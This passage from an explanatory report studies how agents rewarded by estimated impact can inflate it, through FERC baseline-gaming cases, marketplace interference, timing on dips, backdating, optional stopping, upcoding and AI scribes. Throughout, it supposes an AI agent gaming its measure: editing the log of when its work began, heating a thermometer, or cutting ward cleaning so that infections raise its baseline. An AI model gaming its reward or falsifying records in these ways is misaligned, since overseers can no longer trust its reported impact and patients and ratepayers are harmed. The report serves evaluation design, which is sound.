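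The battery could save this energy for later by charging from the grid during the hours that set the baseline, or by holding back its stored power, and then running the house on that power later at night. Only the roughly 10% lost each time a battery charges and discharges would be wasted. But the grid had to supply more power on ordinary evenings. At the lower payment, the household added about twice as much to demand on those evenings as it removed on event days. The program may still have done some good, because a kilowatt saved during a shortage is worth more to the grid than one saved on an ordinary evening, but it paid for about three times the reduction it received.

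The inflated share varied widely by month. At $2, it ranged from 3% in January to 94% in October, so an auditor who checked only January would have found the baseline almost accurate. At $10, it ranged from 19% in January and March to 97% in October. Ellman and Xiao attribute the variation to differences in the chance of events, the household's demand and its solar production.

The exact percentages depend on the battery schedule assumed in the no-payment case, because that schedule determines the starting load. Many schedules would have cost the household the same in that case, and Ellman and Xiao chose one that is simple and realistic for batteries already in homes. The results come from a simulation of a single house.

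Even so, this is the closest of the electricity studies to the case of an AI agent. Nobody told the controller to inflate the baseline, but doing so was part of the plan that minimized the cost it was given. Ellman and Xiao note that customers with such batteries may exploit the payment rule "perhaps without being aware that they are doing so." However, the controller was much simpler than a modern AI agent, and it did not have to discover the opportunity, because the baseline formula was part of the cost it minimized. An agent that learns by trial and error would first have to notice that higher use on one day leads to higher payments on another.

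### Firms that inflated their own baselines

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States, has investigated several companies for doing by hand what the battery controller did in simulation.

The largest sums involved Linde, an industrial gas producer whose Indiana plant needs up to 330 megawatts (MW) of power. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how Linde took part in a demand response program from 2017 to 2022. The grid operator calculated the baseline from ordinary days within the previous 45 days, excluding days when it had accepted an offer to reduce load. Linde worked out that seven days of high use would set the baseline for both weekdays and weekends, and that this baseline would last for the other 38 days of the window. It ran the plant hard for about a week, then offered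 "reductions" every day for about six weeks while running at the lower level it had already planned.

At first Linde mostly rearranged production that it needed anyway. From 2020 it also ran some equipment solely to raise its electricity use, so that later days would look better by comparison, and released the gases this equipment produced into the air. This is the closest real counterpart to wasting energy in the control buildings.

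Linde agreed to give up $48.5 million in revenue and pay a penalty of $10.5 million, and the local utility that had sponsored its participation gave up another $7.7 million. Both accepted FERC's account of the facts but neither admitted nor denied that they had broken the rules. The grid operator had recovered the cost of the payments from other companies in the market, and the utility had passed its share on to households and businesses in Indiana, so people who had no part in the program paid for the inflated estimate.

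FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes a smaller version of the same method at Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a Maine paper mill that normally generated part of its own electricity. The program set a new participant's baseline from its first five business days. On those days in July 2007, the mill cut its generation by about 3 MW shortly before 7 a.m. and bought the missing power from the grid until 6 p.m., which raised its purchases from about 16 MW to about 19 MW. It then resumed its usual generation, and the program recorded its normal purchases as a reduction.

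The replacement power cost the mill about $10,000. Over the next six months the mill received $379,016, about 38 times as much, and FERC found that it had not reduced its use of grid power at all. FERC ordered the mill to repay that amount and imposed a $5 million penalty. Akin Gump's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation of ISO New England* (2013), a law firm's summary, also reports FERC's finding that advisers to a second company, Rumford, had devised a similar plan to cut generation on site.

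Linde and the Lincoln mill both relied on a rule that excluded event days from the baseline. The rule is meant to keep customers who really do use less from lowering their own baselines and earning less the next time. But it also let a customer keep an old baseline almost indefinitely if the operator accepted its offers every day. The mill offered its reductions at the lowest price the program allowed, which made acceptance nearly certain, and twice checked that accepted offers would freeze its baseline. On the few days when the operator did not accept an offer, the baseline moved toward the mill's true use. It fell from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW between July and the following February. The operator later proposed a higher minimum price so that it would accept fewer offers and baselines would adjust more often.

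The best-known case involves Camden Yards, the baseball stadium of the Baltimore Orioles. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes a program in which one method compared power use during an event with use in the two hours before it. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise, the company managing their participation, had told them to switch on everything they could before each event. On September 24, 2010, PJM declared an emergency that would begin in two hours. The stadium turned on its lights, although the Orioles had no game there that day, and so added to demand on a grid that was about to run short.

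Witnesses in Baltimore told PJM about the lights, and PJM refused to use the two-hour comparison for that event or for two others that summer. Under another method, the stadium had still met its commitment, so it could have made a real reduction without the lights. The extra load never earned Enerwise or the stadium any more money. Enerwise paid a $780,000 penalty, but the $20,726 in profit that it returned came from a different problem: it had registered a backup generator that it knew might fail. Like Linde, Enerwise accepted the facts without admitting or denying a violation. The stadium could easily manipulate the two-hour baseline because it learned of the event just as the measurement began, but the manipulation was also easy to detect because anyone nearby could see the lights.

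In April 2026, in its most recent large penalty for imaginary savings, FERC ordered American Efficient and its affiliates to pay $722 million and return about $410 million, plus interest, for an energy-efficiency project that FERC found had not reduced energy use. According to FERC (2026), the company claimed credit for "energy reductions it played no role in producing." Linde and the Lincoln mill raised their energy use on the comparison days, whereas American Efficient changed no one's energy use and took credit for reductions that would have happened anyway. Both faults raise estimated impact above true impact, but stopping agents from affecting the comparison group would prevent only what Linde and the mill did.

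These cases show that some firms inflate baselines when it pays, but not how often, because they include only firms that the authorities caught. They also involve people who understood the payment rule. The law that FERC applied to the Lincoln mill requires proof of a guilty state of mind, which would be hard to establish for the owner of a battery whose controller had raised the baseline unprompted. FERC's staff identified a different kind of violation at Linde. The grid's rules required participants to change their output when the operator directed them to, but Linde had followed its existing plan. Regulators could apply a rule about conduct like this to an automated system without asking what its owner intended.

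### When treated users take sales from controls

In online marketplaces, an experiment can harm its comparison group even when nobody intends it to. A company usually tests a change to its website by showing it to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves. But buyers in both halves compete for the same goods, and sellers in both halves compete for the same customers, so a change that helps one half can hurt the other.

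Thomas Blake and Dominic Coey examined this problem at eBay in *Why Marketplace Experimentation Is Harder than It Seems* (2014). The company had sent marketing emails to some users, withheld them from others, and compared how much the two groups bought. Since each auction has only one winner, a user who bid and won because of an email sometimes beat a control user who would otherwise have bought the item. The comparison counted both the recipient's purchase and the control user's lost purchase as evidence that the emails worked. Blake and Coey estimated that the comparison overstated the campaign's effect by a factor of about two.

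A little algebra explains how the error can become so large. Suppose the two groups are the same size. Let c be the number of new sales that the change creates among treated users, and let s be the number of sales that it moves from controls to treated users. Treated sales rise by c + s and control sales fall by s, so

estimated impact = (c + s) − (−s) = c + 2s,

true impact = (c + s) − s = c.

If the change creates 10 new sales and moves 5 others from the control group to the treated group, the treated group gains 15 and the control group loses 5. The estimate is then 20, twice the true figure, even though only a third of the treated group's extra sales came from the controls. Each moved sale counts twice, as did the load that the cooling system moved between buildings.

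David Holtz, Felipe Lobel and colleagues measured the error at Airbnb, the rental platform, in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*. They ran two versions of the same experiment side by side, both testing a higher platform fee. In one, they randomly assigned individual listings to the higher fee. In the other, they first grouped listings likely to compete for the same guests and then randomly assigned whole groups, so that fewer guests who avoided a more expensive listing would book a control listing instead. By comparing the results, they found that at least 20% of the effect measured in the individual version came from interference.

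The effect on the controls was the opposite of that in the eBay case. The higher fee drove guests away from the treated listings, and some of those guests booked control listings instead. The controls therefore did better than they would have without the experiment, which made the fee increase look more damaging than it was. Compared with the grouped version, the individual version overstated the loss of bookings by at least a quarter. This figure is a minimum because some guests still choose between listings in different groups, so grouping removes only part of the interference. With a fee cut, treated listings would probably draw guests away from controls, making the cut look more effective than it was.

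The Airbnb result is the better supported of the two, because Holtz and colleagues could compare two randomized designs. Neither experiment involved an agent trying to raise its score. Both companies would lose money by acting on inflated estimates, so, unlike Linde and the Lincoln mill, they had a reason to look for the error.

### How selection favors harm to controls

Companies test many changes and keep those with the highest estimated impact. This selection can favor changes that harm the controls, even if their designers never thought about the controls.

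Suppose a marketplace tests two new ways of ranking its products. The first helps buyers find things they would not otherwise have bought, creating 6 new sales for every thousand treated users. The second creates no new sales, but it shows treated users the scarcest items sooner, and they buy 4 that would have gone to controls. By the formula above, the first scores 6 and the second scores 2 × 4 = 8, so the company adopts the second. Once every user has it, there are no controls left to take sales from, and total sales do not rise.

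The bias remains when the company chooses among many changes that each add some new sales and move some sales away from controls. Suppose the new sales c and the moved sales s are independent and normally distributed across changes, with about the same variance. Because the score is c + 2s, its variance is five times that of c, with one fifth coming from c and four fifths from s. On average, then, only a fifth of a winning change's lead over the average score comes from extra new sales, and the rest comes from sales it moved away from controls.

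The same selection works against changes that help everyone. If a change attracts new buyers to the whole marketplace, treated and control sellers may both do better, and the difference between them may be close to zero. Such a change would score lower than one that only moved sales from control sellers to treated sellers.

If a change wins by chance, because its controls happened to have a bad week, a second test will probably expose the mistake. But a change that wins through interference, by taking sales from its controls, will do so again in every later test with the same design, so repeating the test only makes the company more confident in the wrong answer.

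An automated system could run this process much faster. It might generate hundreds of small changes, test each one against a control group, and build new variations on the winners. Each round would favor whatever raised c + 2s, so features that took sales from controls would accumulate even if no person or program ever chose to harm anyone. Staff chose the changes in the eBay and Airbnb experiments, so neither is direct evidence about AI agents. But the argument depends only on how the tests score the changes, not on who or what proposes them. If an AI agent's reward is the measured difference between treated and control users, training selects among its behaviors the way the company selects among its changes.

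## How can an agent gain by choosing when to act?

Wasting energy in control buildings and taking sales from control users both change the control group's outcomes. An agent can also inflate its estimated impact without affecting the control group, by choosing when to act. It waits until outcomes are unusually bad, then acts and takes credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

### Waiting for a bad period

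After an unusually high or low measurement, the next one tends to be closer to the average. *Regression to the mean* (2005) describes this pattern as making natural variation look like real change. A very bad day usually results from both lasting causes and bad luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next day.

Suppose outcomes have a correlation of r from one period to the next, and one period falls x standard deviations below average. The best forecast for the next period is then rx below average, so the expected rebound is

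x − rx = (1 − r)x.

With x = 2 and r = 0.5, the forecast is one standard deviation below average. In a before-and-after comparison, an action that has no effect will therefore seem to have produced a gain of one standard deviation.

In the cooling example, suppose each building's daily use varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, again with r = 0.5. The agent waits until a building uses 110, then switches itself on and changes nothing. Expected use the next day is 105, so the estimated impact is 110 − 105 = 5 units, nearly as much as the 6 units for better valve settings. If daily use follows a normal distribution, a building uses 110 or more on about one day in 44. An agent with one building would have to wait for such a day, but an agent with a thousand buildings would find about 23 such buildings on an average day.

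The designer can't just forbid the agent to act in bad periods, because help is often most useful then. A hospital that treats people at their sickest may be doing what it should, but a before-and-after estimate of its impact would still include recoveries that would have happened without treatment.

A longer period before the action makes the strategy less profitable. If any two periods have the same correlation r, and the baseline is the average of the last k periods, a single bad period just before the action produces an expected rebound of

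(1 − r)x/k.

Averaging the baseline over four periods instead of one cuts the useless action's gain from 1 standard deviation to 0.25. An agent that knows the rule can wait for four periods whose average is unusually low. If that average is as rare as the single bad day, the agent gains about 0.32, still less than a third of the original gain. Averaging helps much less when the dip lasts for months, because the baseline must then reach back to before the dip began. *Could Cognitive Behavioural Therapy Be an Effective Treatment for Long COVID* also recommends averaging several measurements before treatment, because many patients join trials when their symptoms have flared up.

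### Why difference-in-differences does not remove the rebound

Difference-in-differences subtracts the controls' change, which deals with a hot spell that affects every building. But here the agent chose the treated building because of that building's own bad day. The controls had no dip, so they have no rebound to subtract:

[C(after) − C(before)] − [T(after) − T(before)] = (100 − 100) − (105 − 110) = 5.

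A plain difference in means errs in the other direction, giving 100 − 105 = −5, because the treated building has not fully recovered. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* describes the same reversal for a useless acupuncture treatment whose patients happened to start with worse scores than the controls. Comparing final scores makes the treatment look harmful, while comparing changes makes it look helpful.

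The usual remedy, analysis of covariance, subtracts only the part of the initial gap that would have persisted:

[C(after) − T(after)] − r × [C(before) − T(before)] = −5 − 0.5 × (−10) = 0.

Difference-in-differences uses the same formula with r set to 1, which assumes that every gap lasts in full. The correction works if the agent chose when to act using only the recorded outcomes, but it can fail if the agent had other information about what would happen next.

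### The dip before job training

Economists learned about this problem by studying government training programs. In 1978 Orley Ashenfelter reported that trainees' earnings fell sharply just before they enrolled, a pattern now known as Ashenfelter's dip. People often sign up after losing a job. *Methods Used to Evaluate Employment and Training Programs in the Past* notes that they therefore stand to improve more than the average worker even without help, which gives before-and-after measures "a built-in bias toward favorable conclusions."

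The resulting error can be as large as the effect itself. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) reanalyzes data on 185 participants in the National Supported Work program, an American training program of the 1970s. Difference-in-differences with a comparison group of 15,992 people from outside the experiment gave an estimated gain in yearly earnings of $3,621, while the randomized experiment gave $1,794. Adjusting for age, education and other covariates reduced the first estimate to $2,436, which was still $642 too high.

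Analysts often test whether the two groups were already moving apart before treatment. That test did not reveal the bias here, since the difference in trends between 1974 and 1975 was only $198, with a standard error of $280. In 1975 the trainees also earned $12,119 less on average than the comparison group. Much of that gap was probably permanent, so the bias reflects who enrolled as well as when they enrolled.

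### What the timing may depend on

Ghanem and colleagues also studied rules that choose treatment using a given set of information. They show that difference-in-differences is correct for every such rule if and only if the information does not predict how much a unit's outcome would have changed without treatment. This condition becomes harder to meet as the information becomes richer.

| What the choice to act depends on | What must be true without treatment |
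|---|---|
| Chance alone | Nothing further |
| Lasting traits, such as a building's size | The traits do not predict the change in outcome |
| The benefit and cost of acting | Neither one predicts the change in outcome |
| Everything known beforehand, including the latest outcome | Any departure from the average is expected to last in full |
| Anything at all, including later events | Every unit would have changed by the same amount |

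An agent can therefore choose a building because it always uses too much energy without inflating the estimated impact, provided that such buildings follow the same trend as the rest. Choosing a building because it used too much yesterday would inflate the estimate unless the excess is expected to be permanent. Energy use, earnings and symptoms don't meet that condition because they all tend to return at least partly to their usual levels.

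When the condition fails, the theorem implies only that at least one rule for choosing when to act makes the estimate wrong. When people choose whether to take a training course, it might be a rule that nobody follows. But an agent rewarded for the estimate has a reason to find such a rule, and a simple one is to act on the units whose outcomes are about to improve most anyway.

Ghanem and colleagues split the resulting bias into two parts. Let ρ be the share of a unit's departure from the average that is expected to persist. Then

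bias = (ρ − 1) × (treated average before − control average before) + selection on later events.

In the cooling example, the first part is (0.5 − 1) × (110 − 100) = −5 units of energy use, which appears as a saving of 5. For the training program, ρ estimated from the comparison group is 0.695, and the first part is about $3,700. The second part can't be observed. If it was as strong as the equivalent selection before training, it was −$2,049, which would make the total bias about $1,650, compared with an actual bias of $1,827.

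The second part matters more when the agent can predict more than the evaluator can. A cooling agent with access to a building's booking calendar could start running on the evening before a large conference ends. Adjusting for past energy use would not reveal this. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, found a similar problem in data on job training programs. Changes in whether people were working or looking for work drove participation, and methods that controlled only for earnings missed those changes. Assigning start times at random would remove the agent's choice.

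### Choosing the date afterwards

The agents in the next case were company executives whose reward depended directly on a date. A stock option gives its owner the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, which companies usually set at the market price on the day of the grant. The executive gains if the share price rises after that day. The reward therefore depends on a comparison of the share price before and after the grant, and the executive may influence the grant date.

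*On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004) examined 5,977 grants to American chief executives from 1992 to 2002. It measured abnormal returns, meaning returns above or below what the wider market's movements would predict. For the 1,668 grants that did not follow a yearly schedule, the abnormal return averaged −3% over the 30 trading days before the grant, 2% over the 10 days after it, and almost 2% over the next 20. For scheduled grants, it averaged only about −1% over the 30 days before and 1% over the 30 days after.

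Lie found that the part of the return due to the wider market was also unusually low before unscheduled grants and unusually high after them. Executives might have known that good news about their company was coming, but few can predict the whole market from one day to the next. He therefore suggested that companies had chosen at least some of the grant dates in retrospect, picking a past day when the price was low.

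A change in the law made it possible to test whether backdating explained the pattern of returns around option grants. From August 29, 2002, executives had to report grants within two business days, whereas previously they could often wait until after the end of the financial year. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) found that abnormal returns had been about six times as large under the old rule in the week before a grant, and about five times as large in the week after. The pattern vanished for grants reported within one day and was strongest where executives missed the deadline, as about a fifth did. Backdating therefore explains most of the pattern, though some timing continued after the law changed. *Stock Option Grants* reports that abnormal returns in the 30 days after executive grants were 6% before the 2002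 law, 2.4% after it, and 1.2% after stricter disclosure rules in 2006.

An AI agent could do the equivalent of backdating by editing the log that records when its work began. This is far more effective than waiting for a dip, because the agent chooses the date in hindsight and doesn't need to forecast anything. The lowest of 30 unrelated daily readings is, on average, about two standard deviations below the mean, so an agent that can choose its start date afterwards will find a dip of that size in a typical month.

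### Stopping at a lucky peak

An agent that decides when measurement *ends* can gain from chance in a similar way. For example, an agent with no real effect might have a daily estimated impact that is pure noise, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Its reward is the average over the days measured, and it may stop after one day or two. Its best strategy is to stop if the first day is positive and continue otherwise, because a good first day then counts in full while a bad one is averaged with the second day and counts only half. Good first days contribute 0.40 standard deviations to the expected reward and bad ones subtract 0.20, so the agent expects a reward of 0.20 despite having no effect. More chances to stop would raise it further.

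Rewarding the *total* over the days measured would remove this gain, because a bad first day would count in full, as a good one does. This works only if the agent cannot predict the next day's noise. If bad days tend to come in runs, the agent can stop when it sees a run starting.

Companies that run A/B tests, which show two versions of a web page to random groups of users, have studied the same problem among their own staff. The usual test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were equally good. Calling a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05 limits false positives to 5% if the analyst fixed the number of users in advance. But staff often watch the results arrive and stop the test when they like them.

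Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, note that someone who can wait indefinitely and stops at the first significant result will always get a false positive when there is no real effect. In their simulations, the false-positive rate was more than double its intended level by 10,000 observations, a common size for a web experiment. In a real test they present, the result crossed the 95% threshold for a while even though both groups saw the same version.

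Some tests stay valid no matter when the user stops collecting data. After each observation, such a test computes how likely the data would be if there were a real effect, averaged over a range of possible sizes, and divides that by how likely the data would be with no effect. It reports an effect only if this ratio reaches 20. When there is no effect, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how she decides when to leave, so the test's false-positive rate stays at or below 5%.

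*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested a related method on simulated survey experiments with no real effects, checking for significance every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500. Conventional tests produced far too many false positives, while the anytime-valid version kept the false positive rate below 5%. However, across more than 40,000 commercial experiments, Johari and colleagues found that their test sometimes needed two or three times as many observations as a conventional test planned with perfect knowledge of the effect's size. When the planner's guess of that size was wrong by 30% or 50%, their test usually finished much sooner than the conventional one. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system in commercial use at Adobe.

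These tests limit how often a useless action passes, but they don't correct the estimate. If the agent's reward is the observed difference on the day it stops, it gains from stopping at a peak whether or not the result is significant. A designer could instead reward the lower end of an always-valid confidence interval, a range that contains the true difference at least 95% of the time no matter when the agent stops. The agent could also try many useless actions and report only the best. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Johari and colleagues prove that a standard correction, dividing the threshold by the number of tests, still works with their method, but the designer must know how many tests the agent ran.

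### When outcomes are slow

An agent gains more from both kinds of timing when the outcome is slow to measure. A building's meter can supply thousands of readings for the period before the agent acts, so one bad hour hardly changes their average. The data on the training program covered earnings for two years before it and one year after. With so few periods, one unlucky year greatly lowers the baseline and one lucky year greatly raises the result.

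When outcomes are slow, harm can also occur after the measurement ends. Suppose the cooling agent runs the chillers in a way that saves 3 units a day in each building but wears them out. The designer measures for 100 days and estimates a saving of 300 units per building. The worn chillers then use 2 extra units a day for the next 300 days, or 600 units in total. Over the full 400 days, the agent has therefore increased each building's use by 300 units. An always-valid test would not catch this, because the later data do not exist when the agent stops.

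A longer window would catch more of the harm but delay the reward. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith describe this trade-off in the standards the United States once used to judge job-training centers. The benefits of training may last a working lifetime, but following people for years is expensive and delays feedback to managers, so the standards relied on short-run outcomes. An AI agent that learns by trial and error needs quick feedback even more than a manager does, because it may have to try thousands of actions before it finds a good one.

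## How can an agent gain through the data used to predict its baseline?

In the cooling example, one formula predicted a building's energy use without the AI system as 70 units plus 5 for every degree above 20 °C. The formula uses an outdoor thermometer reading, which an agent may be able to change even though its valve settings cannot affect the weather. If the agent directs warm exhaust air past the thermometer so that a 26 °C day is logged as 27 °C, the baseline rises from 100 to 105 units. A building that used its ordinary 100 units then seems to have saved 5, almost as much as the 6 units saved by the real improvement in valve settings.

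The agent gained by changing the records used to predict its baseline, without interfering with the control group or waiting until outcomes were unusually bad. It could also leave the records alone and treat units whose baselines the formula predicts wrongly, or choose the formula itself. Most of the evidence comes from American hospitals and insurers, which record the covariates that the government uses to judge them, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

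### Making patients look sicker

*Risk adjustment* means predicting a patient's outcome from age, sex and recorded illnesses. Regulators use it to avoid punishing hospitals that take sicker patients. The prediction serves as the baseline, although it estimates how those patients would fare at a typical hospital, not how they would fare without any care.

Suppose 150 of a hospital's 1,000 patients return within 30 days of going home, and the formula also predicts 15%. The estimated impact is zero. The staff then start to enter more diagnosis codes for each patient, and the predicted rate rises to 18%. The same 150 patients return, but

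estimated impact = 18% − 15% = 3 percentage points,

so the hospital seems to have prevented 30 readmissions.

Extra codes can inflate the baseline even when they are accurate. When analysts fitted the formula, doctors may have recorded kidney disease only in patients who were very ill with it. If doctors now record every mild case, the formula adds as much predicted risk for each one as it did for a severe case, so the more complete records make the baseline too high.

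A regulator can rescale the formula each year so that predictions match the actual total. This stops hospitals as a whole from looking better, but it makes the predictions too low for those that did not add codes. If half of all hospitals raise their predicted rate from 15% to 18% by adding codes, the average prediction is 16.5%, and the regulator multiplies every prediction by 15/16.5. This gives the hospitals that added codes a baseline of 16.4% and the others a baseline of 13.6%. Every hospital's actual readmission rate is still 15%, so those that changed nothing now appear to do harm.

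### Did American hospitals do this?

In 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which from October 2012 cut payments to hospitals with more readmissions than the risk-adjusted prediction. The program applied to heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. Risk-adjusted readmission rates fell, and many researchers credited the program.

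Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues tested how much of the fall in readmissions came from changes in how hospitals coded diagnoses. The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* reports that they studied 6.3 million admissions between 2008 and 2014 at 3,259 hospitals in the program and 1,115 outside it. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at hospitals in the program and by 20% at the others. The researchers attributed 63% of the reported reduction in readmissions to coding. They could not tell whether hospitals were gaming the measure, recording illnesses they had previously left out, or treating sicker patients.

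Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, found that a change to Medicare's electronic claim form explained much of the decrease. The change raised the number of diagnoses a claim could list from nine or ten to twenty-five. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten. In January 2011, when Medicare encouraged hospitals to switch, 70% listed eleven or more.

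Ody and colleagues calculated each patient's risk twice, once from every code on the previous year's claims and once from only the first nine codes on each claim. With every code, the yearly fall in readmissions was 1.04 percentage points faster after the law passed than before. With nine codes, it was 0.54 points faster, so the new form accounted for 48% of the apparent acceleration. Such a sudden jump, almost two years before the first penalties, looks much more like the result of a new form than of a strategy that hospitals worked out for themselves.

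The program was also fairly hard to game. It ignored many diagnoses that appeared only during the admission under review, so a hospital would have had to record more illnesses during earlier care, some of it from other providers. But the extra codes would have raised a reward based on estimated impact whether or not they were deliberate. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, said a key question was how much of the continued decline after 2014 was also due to coding.

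Evidence of a response to incentives is stronger in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers cover Medicare patients. The government pays an insurer more for members with more recorded illnesses, and the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend. Its margin is therefore predicted cost minus actual cost, which has the same form as f(X) − T in the cooling example.

The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton compared recorded risk across counties as the share of residents in Medicare Advantage changed. Switching insurers does not change the health of a county's older population, so if average recorded risk rises as more people switch, the cause is likely to be coding. According to UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), they estimated that insurers inflated risk scores by 6% to 16%. The highest scores came from the most integrated insurers, such as those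 owned by physicians, where the people who write the codes share in the payment. An AI agent that both acts and keeps the records would be an extreme case of this arrangement.

Geruso recommended that the formula give less weight to the conditions whose codes are easiest to manipulate. That would reduce the gain from adding those codes, but it would also make the prediction less accurate for patients who really have those conditions.

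### When AI writes the records

AI systems now write many of these records. An *AI scribe* listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes, from which the clinic takes its diagnosis and billing codes. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) collects early figures on these scribes. According to the scribe's vendor, Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14% more diagnoses per visit of the kind that raise risk scores. A study at Texas Oncology found that documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit.

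The best-designed study measures billing rather than diagnoses. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) used difference-in-differences to compare 698 physicians who adopted a scribe at the University of California San Francisco with 867 who did not, over 1.2 million visits. Adopters billed 1.81 more units of work a week, worth about $3,044 a year. Some of the increase came from 0.80 more visits a week, but adopters also billed slightly more per visit. Insurers did not reject their claims more often.

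The study adjusted for each patient's recorded illnesses over the previous year. Once a physician had used the scribe for some months, it had helped write part of that record. If the scribe led physicians to record more illnesses, their patients would have looked sicker, and the adjustment would have hidden some of the scribe's effect on billing.

The research firm Trilliant Health found larger changes at six health systems. *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, an article on the trade blog HCC Buddy, reports that the share of new-patient visits billed at high complexity rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. But that period starts five years before the San Francisco hospitals offered their first scribes, and Trilliant called the causes "not clearly understood."

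An increase in codes may only reflect better notes. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* quotes one expert who thinks the increase probably shows that doctors used to under-code their visits. Dai and colleagues also warn against assuming abuse, since busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions. They expect payers to respond by cutting rates for everyone. Clinics that adopt scribes late would then miss the gain but still receive the cut, like the hospitals in the invented example that added no codes.

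These studies suggest that software can substantially change recorded covariates within a short time. If a regulator judged a hospital by a formula fitted to older notes, the hospital could look better within months of installing a scribe, without treating anyone differently. The studies do not show an AI agent manipulating a baseline. Doctors review the notes, and the studies do not report that developers trained the scribes to raise risk scores.

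### Why covariates must come before the action

So far the extra codes have described illnesses patients already had. The risk is greater if the formula uses data recorded after the agent starts acting, because the agent can then cause the condition that raises its baseline.

Suppose an AI agent manages a ward of 100 patients, each with a 5% chance of dying. The formula predicts a 30% chance for any patient with a serious infection, because in past data the infected patients were mostly frail. The agent cuts back on cleaning, and 10 fairly healthy patients become infected. Their risk of death rises to 15%. Then

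baseline = 90 × 5% + 10 × 30% = 7.5 deaths,

actual deaths = 90 × 5% + 10 × 15% = 6.0.

The formula predicts 7.5 deaths and 6 patients die, so the agent seems to have saved 1.5 lives. Without the infections, only 5 patients would have died, so the agent has caused one death. If the infections were as deadly as the formula predicts, 7.5 patients would die and the estimated impact would be zero, which would still hide the harm.

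Medicare tries to keep complications of a hospital's care out of the data used to predict its patients' outcomes. Triche, Xin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims* that risk adjustment should count conditions a patient had on arrival, but not those that could result from the hospital's care. Medicare's measures always count diagnoses from the 12 months before the stay, but they leave out a diagnosis that first appears during the stay if it might be a complication of treatment.

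That rule also discards useful information, because some of those patients arrived with the condition. Hospitals mark whether each diagnosis was present on admission, so Triche and colleagues tested formulas that used these marks. For deaths after heart attacks, the formula's chance of giving a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived rose from 0.728 to 0.774. For readmissions, the improvement was tiny or absent.

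But the hospital enters the marks. Triche and colleagues did not check them, and cite one study in which they agreed with the medical record in 74% of cases and another in which they agreed in 93%. The more accurate formula is better for an evaluator with no reason to expect manipulation. But if the hospital's income depends on the prediction, part of the added accuracy depends on the hospital reporting its own complications honestly. The same problem arises when an AI agent supplies data for a prediction that affects its reward.

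Dates offer weaker protection when an AI agent collects the covariates. In *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis*, Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues (2026) aimed to predict who would benefit most in a set of randomized experiments, including one on a 2008 program for young people in Uganda. They had AI agents search the web for information on local conditions as they were before each experiment. They identify two ways later events can enter this data. An agent may retrieve a page written or edited after the program began. The language model that turns the text into numbers may also have learned about later events in training, so that its output reflects them even when every page is old.

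They prove that the information leaked about a later event cannot exceed

k × β + (what the retrieved summaries reveal),

where k is the number of later training records that mention the event and β is the most that any one record can influence the model. A date filter reduces only the second term, and nobody knows β for ordinary commercial models.

Their tests for leakage through the model gave mixed results. Models trained on later text were no better at recovering future facts, such as the year a person would die, from biographies written while the person was alive. But when the researchers deliberately trained a model on one future fact, they could recover it until they added enough noise to damage the model's fluency. They conclude that filtering by date is necessary but not sufficient.

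The agents in this study did not see the outcomes and had nothing to gain from a leak. An agent with a stake in the baseline could use what it knows about later events. If it were asked to describe a program's towns as they were before the program, it might pick gloomy articles about the towns it knows later did well. Every article would have an acceptable date, but the predicted outcomes for those towns would be too low and the program's estimated impact too high.

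### Choosing whom to treat

An agent that cannot alter any record may still choose its treated units. Wang and colleagues, whose patients A and B illustrated the trouble with rewarding averages, analyze this choice in general. A regulator sets a reward, and a hospital responds by treating whichever patients maximize it. For patients with recorded characteristics x, let μ₀(x) be the average outcome without treatment and μ₁(x) the average outcome with it, so that the effect of treatment is

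τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x).

The regulator uses an estimate of μ₀(x) as the baseline. The *loss* is the total benefit under the best possible choice of patients minus the total benefit under the hospital's choice.

| What the regulator rewards | Whom the hospital treats | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome of treated patients | Only those with the highest μ₁(x) | No limit |
| Average effect on treated patients | Only those with the highest τ(x) | All the benefit available |
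| Total effect on treated patients | Everyone with τ(x) above zero | Zero |

Rewarding the average effect gives the hospital no reason to treat people whom treatment harms. This limits the loss, because the result is no worse than treating nobody.

Wang and colleagues compared the three rewards on 300 records of horses with colic. They fitted a model of survival with and without surgery, then treated its predictions as the truth. Rewarding the average outcome produced none of the possible benefit. Rewarding the average effect produced about 5% of it, because the policy that scored best under that reward operated on roughly one horse. Rewarding the total effect produced all of the benefit, and that policy operated on 24% of the horses.

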